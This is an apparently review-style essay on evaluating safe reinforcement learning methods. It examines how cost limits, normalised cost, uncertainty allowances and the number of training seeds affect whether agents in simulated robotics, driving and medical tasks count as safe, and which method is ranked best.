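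The experiments are less clear about how much reward an agent loses by meeting a tail limit. McCarthy and colleagues also trained agents to control a building's temperature through random power cuts, with a limit of 720 on the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. ORAC met this limit with a reward of −1,299. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher reward of −606, but its mean cost was 773, so it did not meet even the weaker limit of 720 on mean cost. The difference in reward therefore combines the effect of meeting a tail limit with the effect of meeting any limit at all.

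Lee and colleagues report a cost of exactly zero on four navigation tasks, averaged over the last ten episodes. The same table compares this result with an agent that has no constraint. These tasks use costs of 0 or 1, for which their step-by-step CVaR is a rescaled average. The results show that a strict constraint can work, but they aren't evidence that a tail constraint works better than a mean constraint with a lower limit.

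Tetteh and Fleming tested that alternative on simulated running robots. In a comparison with one training run per setting, ordinary Lagrangian methods with a stricter limit on mean cost also kept cost in the worst tenth of episodes within 25, without losing much return. A team that cares about the worst episodes therefore doesn't have to train on a tail measure.

Navigation was much harder. On the level-1 goal task, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including two that used CVaR directly. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still averaged more than about 130. McCarthy and colleagues had apparently succeeded on the same task with WCSAC. Its reward was 33.8, and the worst half of its episodes averaged 8.7, below the limit of 10.

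McCarthy and colleagues shortened the episodes from 1,000 steps to 400, made each simulated step longer and trained for five times as many steps. They also measured a much larger tail. When Tetteh and Fleming ran an adaptation of ORAC on the 1,000-step task with eight hazards, its return was close to 27 but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 177. That was a single training run with a different penalty scheme, so it is unclear whether McCarthy and colleagues' success came from the method, the training time or the altered task.

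## How does the acceptable risk level change which method wins?

Two teams that use the same environment, cost function and risk measure can still name different winners if they choose different cost limits. Keswani and colleagues and *CRAX* both use a common rule, which discards every method whose mean cost exceeds the limit and picks the one with the highest return among the rest. Methods that take more risks often earn more reward, so a looser limit can let in a method that beats the previous winner.

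### Three limits, three outcomes

Keswani and colleagues' results for FOCAL, their offline method, show how the acceptable risk level changes which method wins. They compared FOCAL with seven other methods on nine simulated driving tasks, at a cost limit of 5 per episode. The table covers FOCAL and two earlier offline methods, FISOR and LSPC, and adds the number of tasks each would pass if the limit were halved or doubled.

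| | FISOR | FOCAL | LSPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalised return | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Average cost per episode | 1.3 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Tasks passed at a limit of 2.5 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Tasks passed at a limit of 5 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Tasks passed at a limit of 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At a limit of 2.5, FISOR is clearly the best of the three methods. At 5, FISOR and FOCAL are almost level, and LSPC fails most tasks. At 10, all three pass every task, and LSPC's return is over 60% higher than either of the others'. LSPC would then have the highest return of any passing method on eight of the nine tasks.

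These recalculated verdicts apply to existing policies. FISOR and FOCAL train to avoid every violation and do not use a numerical limit, so their rows would probably stay the same in a new experiment. LSPC might behave differently if its users trained or tuned it for another limit.

The cost limit doesn't always change which method wins. On the level-1 goal task with a car, FOCAL narrowly had both the highest return and the lowest cost of all eight methods, so it wins at any limit it meets.

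### How much do limits differ, and what does normalised cost hide?

Published risk limits for closely related tasks differ by more than a factor of two. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) tested methods that learn what is unsafe from people's judgements, and used different limits for different Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Other teams used one limit for all their tasks.

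| | Goal task | Button task | Speed-limit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| *CRAX* | 25 | No such task | 25 |
| Li, Ruan and Geng | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Keswani and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Li, Ruan and Geng allow four times as much cost as Keswani and colleagues on the button task but half as much on the speed-limit tasks, so neither team is stricter overall. Wagner and colleagues use a cost limit of 0 on the level-2 goal task.

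Papers often report normalised cost, which is the measured cost divided by the limit:

$$C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{J}{d}$$

Normalised cost is J/d, where J is a policy's mean cost per episode and d is the cost limit. A policy passes if its normalised cost is 1 or less. A policy with a mean cost of 15 passes at a limit of 25, where its normalised cost is 0.6, but fails at a limit of 10, where it is 1.5.

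Keswani and colleagues report a real case with almost the same numbers. Behaviour cloning, a baseline that imitates the recorded data, had a normalised cost of 1.54 on the level-1 goal task with a car. Their limit was 10, so the unnormalised cost was 15.4, which would give a normalised cost of 0.62 at a limit of 25. This conversion is exact because behaviour cloning does not use the limit. A paper that used 25 could therefore list this baseline as safe, while one that used 10 could list the same behaviour as unsafe.

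For methods that do use the limit, normalised cost can make very different policies look alike. When Spoor and colleagues trained the hazard-avoiding robot with limits of 10 and 25, its mean costs were 9.06 and 25.52, or 0.91 and 1.02 when divided by those limits. The second robot spent almost three times as long in hazards, but its normalised cost was only slightly higher. Lagrangian methods push the cost towards the limit, so their normalised cost tends to be near 1 whatever the limit is.

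Normalised cost is also undefined when the limit is 0, because it is the cost divided by the limit. Readers who want to compare studies with strict and lenient limits need the raw cost.

### What happens when researchers vary the limit?

Because the limit also shapes training, researchers have to train new agents at each limit to see its full effect. A few recent studies have done so.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, trained a simulated car to join a busy motorway. They tried cost limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, with five seeds each. The average cost depended heavily on the limit, while the average reward changed only slightly. Loose limits made training unstable and raised the cost considerably, and very tight limits slowed learning. Both reward and cost were best at 0.01.

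They conclude that designers can tune the limit for safety without losing reward. By contrast, the hazard-avoiding robot's return more than tripled when Spoor and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 25. One possible reason for the difference is that a collision also prevents the car from merging, so safety and success conflict less than they do for a robot with a shortcut through a hazard. The car also has a separate safety check that replaces actions likely to cause a collision, so the limit controls only part of its behaviour.

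Li, Yuan and colleagues varied the limit only for their own method, so the experiment cannot show whether the ranking of methods would change. They also scored success by a different standard from the one used in training. A merge counted as successful if the car reached its goal with a total cost below 0.5, five times the loosest limit they tried.

In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) compared methods across a much narrower range of limits. They used intensive-care records to simulate a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agent controls the oxygen supply, a blood-pressure drug and intravenous fluids. An episode counts as safe if the patient's blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, stays below 8.5 mmol/L after the first 20 hours.

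This experiment varied the cost limit used in training from 2.8 to 3.3 and allowed 10 treatment decisions per episode. It trained two versions of both CPO and a related method, PCPO, one in which the agent chose when to make its next decision and one in which decisions came at equal intervals.

Loosening the limit did not steadily reduce patient safety. CPO with flexible timing kept nearly every episode safe at some limits but fewer at others. PCPO with flexible timing did well at the lower limits and became less stable as the limit changed. The severity of organ failure did not rise or fall steadily with the limit either. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the limit together with the algorithm and the timing of decisions, instead of treating it as a fixed detail.

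Chance is another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues trained one policy per method and then tested it with five random seeds, so their error bars show variation between tests, not between training runs. If they followed the same procedure here, each point on their graph comes from a single training run, and a poor result at one limit could be due to an unlucky run rather than an unsuitable limit.

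In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano. In this experiment, four hands played one piece, and the agent incurred a cost for using too much motor power. They trained two constrained methods, CPO and CUP, at cost limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. Each combination of method and limit had three seeds and 5 million training steps.

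The team may have derived these odd-looking limits from an average cost per step, although the paper does not explain the choice. The piece used in their other four-hand power tests lasts 720 steps. If this experiment used the same piece, the limits correspond to average costs of 0.006, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.2 per step.

As expected, CPO earned less reward and played less accurately at the two stricter cost limits than at the two looser ones. CUP did not follow this pattern, and its final playing was least accurate at the loosest limit. Both methods finished with mean costs above the strictest limit, 4.32, so neither would count as safe at that limit.

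The gap between CPO and CUP therefore depends on the limit, which is the most direct evidence that a ranking could change. It is harder to establish whether the ranking does change, because Xu and colleagues show the scores in separate graphs without printing the numbers. The captions also refer to five limits, while the text and the experimental design list four.

Li, Ruan and Geng instead varied the limit used in training while keeping the true limit fixed. On the goal task, their baseline PPO-BT, which learns costs from people's comparisons in the standard way, had a mean cost of 26.97 against a limit of 20. When they retrained it with stricter targets of 18, 15 and 10, its cost fell, but they report that it still balanced return and safety less well than their own method. This is a fairer comparison than recording only that the baseline failed, since a baseline can miss a limit merely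 because its target was slightly wrong.

### Should every task have the same limit?

Using the same risk limit for every task is easy to state and leaves researchers little room to adjust the limit in their own favour. But the same number can be strict on one task and have no effect on another.

*CRAX* uses a cost limit of 25 on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, stayed within this limit on 3 of the 24 combinations. On two of these, it won by having the highest reward of any method within the limit. The limit did not test safe training in those cases, because an agent trained only for reward already met it.

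Ji and colleagues' tasks vary just as much. To meet a cost limit of 25, an agent must incur about 55% less cost than unconstrained PPO on the easiest goal task and 93% less on one of the button tasks.

A uniform limit can also make it hard to tell why a result is poor. Xu and colleagues kept the total power limit at 14.4 for two, three and four robot hands, which allows 7.2 per hand with two hands but only 3.6 with four. The agents with four hands earned less reward and had more trouble keeping the cost down. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding hands can make safe training harder, but the smaller allowance per hand may explain part of the difficulty. They acknowledge that changing the number of hands also changes other aspects of the task.

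Li, Ruan and Geng instead set higher limits for harder tasks, from 5 for the speed-limit tasks to 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. They say this follows standard protocols, although Ji and colleagues used a limit of 25 for both speed-limit and button tasks.

The results in the paper that proposes PbCRL show why a stricter uniform limit could be uninformative. If we applied a limit of 25 to the paper's trained policies on the box and button tasks, only one of the three methods that learn from human judgements, RLSF, would pass. RLSF would win because it barely attempted the tasks, with returns of 1.07 and −2.01, compared with 3.20 and 8.73 for PbCRL. Retrained agents might do better, but a limit that few methods can meet while still doing something useful won't distinguish between them.

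The drawback of task-specific limits is that small changes can determine which method wins. The table gives Li, Ruan and Geng's results on two speed-limit tasks, where the limit was 5.

| | RLSF | PbCRL | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah robot: return | 2,084 | 2,367 | 2,494 |
| HalfCheetah robot: mean cost | 3.26 | 4.66 | 5.58 |
| Humanoid robot: return | 4,816 | 5,247 | 5,948 |
| Humanoid robot: mean cost | 4.05 | 4.85 | 5.89 |

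At the published limit of 5, PbCRL wins on both robots. If the limit were 4.5, only RLSF would pass. If it were 6, all three would pass and PPO-BT would win. The differences in cost are also small compared with the variation between seeds, which was about 2 for PPO-BT on both robots.

Nothing indicates that Li, Ruan and Geng chose 5 for this reason. Their three methods learn partly from labels that mark an episode as safe if its true cost is within the limit, so a different limit would have changed the labels and produced different policies. On a third speed-limit task, their limit favours PPO-BT, which meets it with a higher return than PbCRL. Still, readers cannot tell from results at a single limit whether PbCRL would keep its advantage at a slightly different one.

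Scaling the limit with difficulty also gives the most generous limits to the tasks with the most opportunities for harm. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since a good test should be neither trivial nor impossible. But if the obstacles represented people, a crowded room would not justify more collisions.

One compromise is to choose a rule for setting the limit before running any experiments, such as 20% of an unconstrained agent's cost. This would make the limits similarly demanding across tasks and leave less room for picking a favourable number. More dangerous tasks would still get a larger allowance, so the rule would be suitable for comparing methods but could not justify using one on a real robot.

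### Where do the limits come from?

Many limits in this field have little to do with how much harm is acceptable. *CRAX* describes its limit as adjustable so that researchers can make a task harder or easier. Li, Yuan and colleagues list the cost limit as a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers tune to improve results, and identify 0.01 as the best value because cost and reward were both best there. Tuning the limit is a sensible way to train a good agent, but it reverses the usual order, in which someone decides how much risk is acceptable and then checks whether the agent meets that standard.

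Other limits are inherited from earlier work. Keswani and colleagues took their limits of 10 and 5 from the paper that introduced FISOR. Reusing these limits helps comparison, but they came from the team that developed FISOR, which does especially well when limits are strict, as the driving results show. That doesn't make the limits unfair, but an inherited limit still needs a justification beyond its use in earlier work.

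Li, Yuan and colleagues propose setting the limit based on the user's attitude to risk and the density of traffic. A cautious passenger would get a lower limit than an impatient one. This at least connects the limit to somebody's preferences. However, a risky merge also endangers people in other cars, who have no say in the setting, so the passenger's preference could reasonably adjust the limit only within bounds that someone else has set.

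The lactate threshold of 8.5 mmol/L has the clearest connection to real harm. Wang and colleagues cite clinical evidence that the risk of death rises progressively with lactate and that a level of about 8 indicates severe illness, but this evidence doesn't establish an exact cutoff. Convenience also influenced the choice, since they say that 8.5 avoids making the agent too restrictive during training.

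The same threshold of 8.5 was very hard to meet in one simulation and trivial in another. On the model of a single patient with eight treatment decisions, PCPO with flexible timing kept 99.6% of episodes safe. PCPO with fixed timing kept only 4.6% safe, and two versions of an unconstrained method kept 3.2% and 0.2% safe. When Wang and colleagues tested the same four types of agent on models built from groups of similar patients, all four met the threshold.

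They then lowered the threshold for that test from 8.5 to 3.5 mmol/L because this gave a more informative comparison. The team had argued on clinical grounds that an agent that fails at 8.5 has let the patient become critically ill. The new threshold did separate the methods, but the paper offers no comparable argument about the harm when an agent fails only at 3.5.

In established fields, safety engineers usually base the acceptable risk on how serious the consequence would be. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for certifying airliners, for example, manufacturers should show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft has a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. That target applies to a defined event and period of exposure, and less serious failures have looser targets. A limit of 25 steps in a simulated hazard has no equivalent justification, but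 it can still be useful for comparing algorithms.

### Testing at several limits

If no single limit is clearly right, researchers can train and test each method at several limits and report the return and raw cost at each. Readers can then look up the limit closest to their needs and see whether the ranking of methods changes, and at roughly which limit.

This kind of test also shows whether a method responds to the limit. A method with nearly the same cost at limits of 10 and 40 may just be cautious, and it can't use a looser limit to earn more reward. A looser limit permits everything a stricter one does, so in principle the best achievable return can't fall when the limit rises. CUP's poor result at the loosest limit in the piano experiment therefore points to a problem in training or to chance.

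Averaging the results over all the limits would discard much of this information. If one method is best at a limit of 5 and another at a limit of 40, their averages might be equal, although a user who knows which of these limits applies would do better with one of them. A team could also favour a cautious method by testing mostly strict limits. A sensible range would run from a limit that almost no method can meet to one that even an unconstrained agent meets.

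The main obstacle is computing time, because most constrained methods need new training runs for each limit. The piano experiment needed 24 runs for two methods on one task. Testing all 14 safe reinforcement learning methods in *OmniPiano* the same way would take 168 runs per task.

Faster simulators make it more practical to test methods at several cost limits. The full *CRAX* evaluation takes about two weeks on one high-end graphics processor, and *CRAX* estimates that an equivalent evaluation on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. Six of the eight methods tested use the cost limit. If every method takes about the same time, testing those six at four limits instead of one would extend the *CRAX* evaluation to about six and a half weeks and the Safety-Gymnasium one to about three years. *CRAX* examines several limits in an additional experiment, but its main results all use a limit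 of 25.

Some methods do not need retraining for each limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer, one of the baselines that Keswani and colleagues tested, takes the desired cost as an input, so a user can request a different cost from the same trained network. FOCAL needs no retraining because its training does not use the numerical limit. The same FOCAL policy can be scored at every limit, but it behaves the same way at each one, even when the user would accept more risk for better performance.

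## What allowance does a safety claim make for uncertainty?

Researchers can only estimate a policy's cost, and they allow for the uncertainty in different ways when comparing the estimate with an exact limit. The same measurements can therefore count as safe in one study and unsafe in another, even if both use the same limit.

The uncertainty has three sources. The environment is random, so a policy's cost varies from episode to episode. Researchers may also not know the environment's true dynamics. For example, the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one. Finally, every average has some error because testing is limited.

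Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate randomness from ignorance by writing a robot's next state as

$$x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t$$

where x is the state, a is the action, w is random noise and f* is a fixed but unknown function. More data can reveal f*, but it can't make w predictable. More testing doesn't remove randomness either. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, a policy can meet the limit on average and still be unsafe in its worst episodes. A million more test episodes would measure the cost of those episodes more precisely without making them any rarer.

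The table lists five common allowances. J is the true mean cost, Ĵ is the measured mean and d is the cost limit.

| Allowance | Formula | What it covers | What a paper must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance around the limit | $\hat{J} \le (1+\kappa)\,d$ | Limited testing, if κ reflects the measurement error | κ |
| Stricter limit in training | $\hat{J} + m \le d$ | Whichever errors the team included in m | m and how the team calculated it |
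| Permitted violation probability p | $\mathbb{P}[\,p \le \epsilon\,] \ge 1-\delta$ | Randomness (through ε) and limited testing (through δ) | ε, δ and the number of test episodes |
| Set of possible dynamics F | $\max_{f \in F} J(\pi, f) \le d$ | Ignorance of the dynamics | F |
| Injected noise | $a' = a + \eta,\ \eta \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$ | Randomness of the kind injected | σ, its units, and whether it applies in training, testing or both |

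### One measurement, three verdicts

Suppose a policy has a measured mean cost of 24, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 to 27, and the limit is 25. If a paper compares only the mean with the limit, as Keswani and colleagues do, the policy counts as safe. If the upper end of the interval must also be within the limit, the policy does not count as safe, because 27 is above 25. If the paper then adds a 10% tolerance, the limit becomes 27.5 and the policy counts as safe again.

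These rules also lead to different mistakes. The table shows how often each rule would pass a policy whose true mean is 26 and one whose true mean is 23, assuming normally distributed errors and an interval of fixed width.

| Rule | Verdict on the example | Passes a true mean of 26 | Passes a true mean of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean within 25 | Safe | 26% | 90% |
| Upper bound within 25 | Not safe | Under 1% | 26% |
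| Upper bound within 27.5 | Safe | 16% | 84% |

The strict rule almost never passes the policy that is over the limit, but it also rejects the acceptable one about three times in four. More runs would narrow the interval, so the rule would reject the acceptable policy less often. With enough runs, the rule with a tolerance would pass both policies, because a limit of 25 with a 10% tolerance is equivalent to a limit of 27.5.

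A small tolerance can change whether many published results count as safe. In an additional experiment, Li, Ruan and Geng trained four methods on six tasks with a cost limit of 20. Ten of the 24 mean costs exceeded the limit, but five of those were between 20.25 and 20.78, so a 5% tolerance would halve the number of failures. Two of those five came from Li, Ruan and Geng's own method and two from PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs.

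A team that chooses its tolerance after seeing the results can pick one that favours its own method. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through long reasoning tasks, avoids this by fixing the tolerance and the confidence level before training. A trained policy qualifies if the upper bound on its mean cost is at most the budget plus the tolerance. Each bound also needs a higher confidence as the number of candidate policies grows, because the best of many may have passed by luck. With 20 candidates and an overall confidence of 95%, each bound needs a confidence of 99.875%.

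### Aiming below the reported limit

A team can also train its agent to meet a stricter limit than the one it reports. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, run thousands of copies of a simulated robot and update the policy after every 10 steps. The program has to estimate the cost of a whole episode from short fragments that start at different points in the episode. The training rule is

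$$\hat{J} + \beta + \varepsilon \le d$$

where β allows for the limited number of fragments. The term ε allows for a mismatch in their starting states, which earlier versions of the policy helped to produce. If the rule holds, the true mean cost is within d with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula for β is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{E}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)}$$

where E is the number of copies, S² is the variance of their individual cost estimates, and R is the largest value that one estimate can take.

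The choice of δ can roughly double the second term. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of at most 1 per step, R is 1,000. With 2,000 copies, the second term alone is 4.3 if δ is 0.05 and 8.9 if δ is 0.001. With 8,000 copies, it is 1.1 and 2.2 for the same values of δ. Readers who know only the reported limit can't work out the stricter limit that the agent trained under.

The table shows Lim and Yoo's results for CPO on a goal task with the point robot, where the limit was 25.

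| Copies | Return without margin | Cost without margin | Return with margin | Cost with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.57 | 27.08 | 7.56 | 13.88 |
| 4,000 | 17.28 | 26.27 | 13.42 | 20.00 |
| 8,000 | 21.23 | 27.02 | 18.83 | 21.19 |

All three agents trained without the margin exceed the limit, but would pass with a 10% tolerance. The margin brings every agent within the limit. With 2,000 copies, the margin also halves the return and leaves the cost at not much more than half the limit.

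The guarantee assumes that costs are bounded, that the copies are independent, and that ε is large enough to cover the mismatch in starting states. The program estimates ε with a neural network, so the theorem does not fully cover the version that Lim and Yoo tested. They also tried replacing observed costs with a learned prediction of future cost. The margin does not allow for errors in that prediction, and the mean cost still exceeded 25 in three of six tests.

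A larger margin is not always safer. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) tested adding a constant to the agent's cost estimates. Violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3.

### A violation probability held with a stated confidence

A claim about violation probability needs two small numbers, which are easy to confuse. The permitted probability ε is the share of episodes that may be unsafe, while δ is the chance that the claim about ε is wrong.

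Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use 1,000 sampled runs, or scenarios, and set δ to 0.001. They label each run safe or unsafe and fit a boundary around the states from which the agent tends to stay safe. If k of N runs are unsafe and the boundary has q adjustable parameters, their theorem permits any ε for which

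$$\binom{k+q-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+q-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta$$

After extra training on risky situations, their bounds on the violation probability were 9% and 18% for a four-legged robot, and 10% and 15% for a cart balancing a pole. Even at 99.9% confidence, the 18% bound means only that no more than 18% of the four-legged robot's runs are unsafe.

Prashant and Easwaran calculated these bounds with a simpler formula:

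$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\left(k+q-1+\sqrt{2(k+q-1)\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

This simpler formula allows less for uncertainty than the theorem does. With no unsafe runs in 1,000 and two parameters, the theorem gives a bound of 0.92% at 99.9% confidence. The formula gives 0.47%, which the theorem supports only at about 95% confidence.

The guarantee assumes that every starting state is safe and that the sampled runs represent the conditions the agent will meet in use. It therefore accounts for randomness and limited testing but not for uncertainty about the dynamics. For example, if the simulated floor has the wrong friction, running more scenarios on it won't correct the error.

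Prashant and Easwaran describe 1,000 and 0.001 as user-selected values and discuss such choices in an appendix. The value of δ probably matters less than the number of unsafe runs. With 100 unsafe runs and two parameters, the simpler formula gives 13.8% at a δ of 0.001 and 12.6% at 0.05. More seriously, the main text does not specify what counts as unsafe in either task, so readers can't tell what the 18% refers to.

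### A set of possible dynamics

A team that doesn't know the exact dynamics can require the policy to meet the limit under every set of dynamics it considers plausible. Vignola and colleagues use a statistical model that predicts the robot's next state and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Their set of plausible dynamics, F, contains every function that stays within the model's error bands.

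No program can check all of these functions, so the method draws M of them at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit on each one. Under the theory's assumptions, the true mean cost stays within the original limit throughout training with probability at least 1 − 2δ, although the cost of an individual episode may still exceed that limit.

The user has to supply a number B, which bounds how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model. The guarantee does not apply if the real robot differs by more than this. The user also needs at least one policy that is safe under all the dynamics that B permits. The number of functions to draw is

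$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-\exp\left(-n\left(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2+\phi\right)\right)\right)}$$

where n is the number of state variables and φ is a non-negative term that grows as the user demands a closer match to the true dynamics. Even with φ at zero, a B of 3 and a δ of 0.001 require 619 functions for one state variable and about 450 million for four.

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this number can be large but report that far fewer are enough in practice. With fewer, the evidence for safety is experimental. In two simulated balancing tasks, agents that met the limit on every sampled function stayed safe throughout training, while agents that met it only on the average prediction did not. An experiment with a real remote-controlled car showed a similar pattern over three seeds, but it used a group of neural networks instead of the statistical model in the theory.

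### Noise added to actions

Lee and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every action, in training and testing. Their simulated tasks were otherwise deterministic, and each robot started every episode in the same state. All the variation between a trained policy's test episodes therefore came from noise the researchers chose.

The paper describes its noise level of 0.05 as 5% of the action range, but it scales actions to between −1 and 1, a range of 2, so the noise level is 2.5%. It explains why noise was needed but not why this amount was chosen. The experiment's results apply to noise that averages zero and changes at every step. They give no guarantee for other disturbances, such as a worn motor that always pulls slightly to the left.

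### When can readers compare two ranges of disturbance?

Suppose one team guarantees safety under disturbances of up to 10% of its robot's maximum motor force, and another guarantees it under disturbances of up to 5%. If the first robot's maximum force is 20 newtons and the second's is 100, the guarantees cover 2 newtons and 5 newtons, so the second covers the larger push despite its smaller percentage. A reader would need to know both maximum forces to see this.

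Scaled actions cause the same problem, since noise of 0.05 can correspond to a different physical force for each Safety Gym robot. Ray and colleagues suggest that future work could scale actions so that a fixed distance corresponds to a fixed amount of energy.

Once both ranges are in newtons and concern the same robot and the same kind of push, a guarantee up to 5 newtons includes one up to 2 newtons. Guarantees about different physical quantities can't be compared without a model that connects those quantities. For example, knowing that a robot is safe when friction is within 20% of its expected value is not enough to work out how hard someone can safely push it.

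The pattern of errors over time matters too. Suppose an action error of 1 moves a robot 1 centimetre off course at each step. Over 1,000 steps, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically moves it about 1.6 centimetres off course, because most of the errors cancel, whereas a constant error of 0.05 moves it 50 centimetres. Gaussian noise also has no maximum, and with this standard deviation it exceeds 0.1 in either direction at about 4.6% of steps. Testing with such noise therefore does not guarantee safety under all disturbances up to 0.05 or 0.1.

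*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* measures constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer separately, so readers can at least distinguish how well an agent satisfies constraints under normal conditions from how well it withstands disturbances.

### When the limit itself is unknown

All these allowances assume that somebody knows the limit. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider cases in which nobody does, such as the safe dose of a new drug. Their agent receives a noisy reading of the limit at every step and averages recent readings for each combination of state, action and step. The allowance for error in that average is

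$$\zeta = \min\left\{H,\ \sqrt{\frac{4H^2\ln(mSAHT/\delta)}{\max(1,N)}}\right\}$$

where H is the number of steps per episode, T is the number of episodes, m is the number of constraints, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of readings. Zuo and He write the limit as a minimum safety score, so their cautious version adds ζ to the estimate. For a maximum cost, a cautious agent would subtract it.

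The allowance shrinks slowly. With one constraint, 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 1,000 episodes and a δ of 0.05, it stays at its maximum of 10 until the agent has 73 readings for the same combination. After 1,000 readings, it is still 2.7.

Zuo and He prove that the total violation over T episodes grows no faster than roughly the square root of T. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing. In this total, episodes that exceed the required score can offset episodes that fall short. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that some policy can meet the estimated limit with a margin. The main text is theoretical and does not choose a numerical δ. It also proposes a setting between cautious and optimistic estimates but gives no rule for choosing it.

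*TraCeS* (2025) gives the agent even less information, hiding both the costs and the limit. The agent learns from labels that accept or reject whole episodes. In one test, the researchers produced these labels from a limit of 50, so the agent was inferring a standard they had already set.

Before an agent starts using noisy readings to learn at what dose a drug becomes toxic, people have to decide how many patients the trial may harm in the process, because the readings can't establish that limit.

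## How many training runs and test episodes does a safety claim need?

A claim that one trained agent is safe needs many test episodes, and a claim that a training method reliably produces safe agents needs many training runs. Researchers who propose a new method usually want to make the second kind of claim, but many have only three to ten runs to support it.

### Why more episodes cannot replace more runs

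*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to one laboratory rat and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. A researcher who watches one rat run a maze a thousand times learns a lot about that rat but almost nothing about how much other rats of its subspecies differ from it.

The same is true of an average cost. Suppose a team trains R agents and tests each in E episodes. The variance of the overall mean is

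$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{J})=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{R\,E}$$

where σ_run is the standard deviation of the agents' true mean costs and σ_ep is the standard deviation of one agent's cost from episode to episode. More episodes shrink only the second term. The table shows the result for a σ_run of 5 and a σ_ep of 30.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Standard error of the mean cost |
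|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.5 |

With three training runs, the error stays at 2.9 or higher no matter how many test episodes are added. Increasing the number of runs tenfold reduces the error far more than increasing the number of episodes a hundredfold.

The runs also need different seeds. *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, makes the simulator fully repeatable. Five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while five with different seeds spread widely. Repeatability helps when rerunning an experiment, but the five identical runs provide no more evidence about the method than one.

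### How many seeds are enough?

The most direct evidence on how many seeds safe reinforcement learning needs comes from *CRAX*, which trained all eight of its methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of its eight tasks. It calculated a 95% confidence interval for each final score and expressed half the interval's width as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over tasks, methods, and both reward and cost, this half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further seeds reduced it much less.

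The averages hide large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the goal and circle tasks but about 30% on three harder ones. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

When a cost is close to its limit, even the narrowest of these intervals may be too wide to show whether the method is safe. For example, if the mean cost is 24 and the limit is 25, a half-width of 5% gives an interval from 22.8 to 25.2, which includes the limit.

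Comparing two methods can take even more seeds. The standard formula for the number of seeds per method is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true difference, σ is the standard deviation across seeds, α is the significance level, 1 − β is the chance of detecting the difference, and each z is a percentile of the normal distribution. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, n is about 15.7 σ²/Δ². *What Broke & Why* (2026) does this calculation for language models trained by reinforcement learning, whose scores varied by about 5 percentage points between seeds. A 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain needs 44, and a 2-point gain needs 99.

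The formula also applies to the speed-limit results of Li, Ruan and Geng, where mean costs of 4.66 and 5.58 fell on either side of a limit of 5. If both methods' costs varied by about 2 between seeds, as PPO-BT's did, a team would need about 75 seeds per method to detect that difference of 0.92 reliably.

### When three runs agree

On two of the tasks in *CRAX*, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs gave similar results by chance, as the next 17 showed. The researchers could not have known this from the three-seed interval, because its width depends on the spread of those same three runs.

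This is especially likely when a method usually works but occasionally fails badly. Patterson and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, DQN, on a simple navigation task where about 5% of runs ended with very poor performance. At that rate, ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and three runs would include none 86% of the time. It would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

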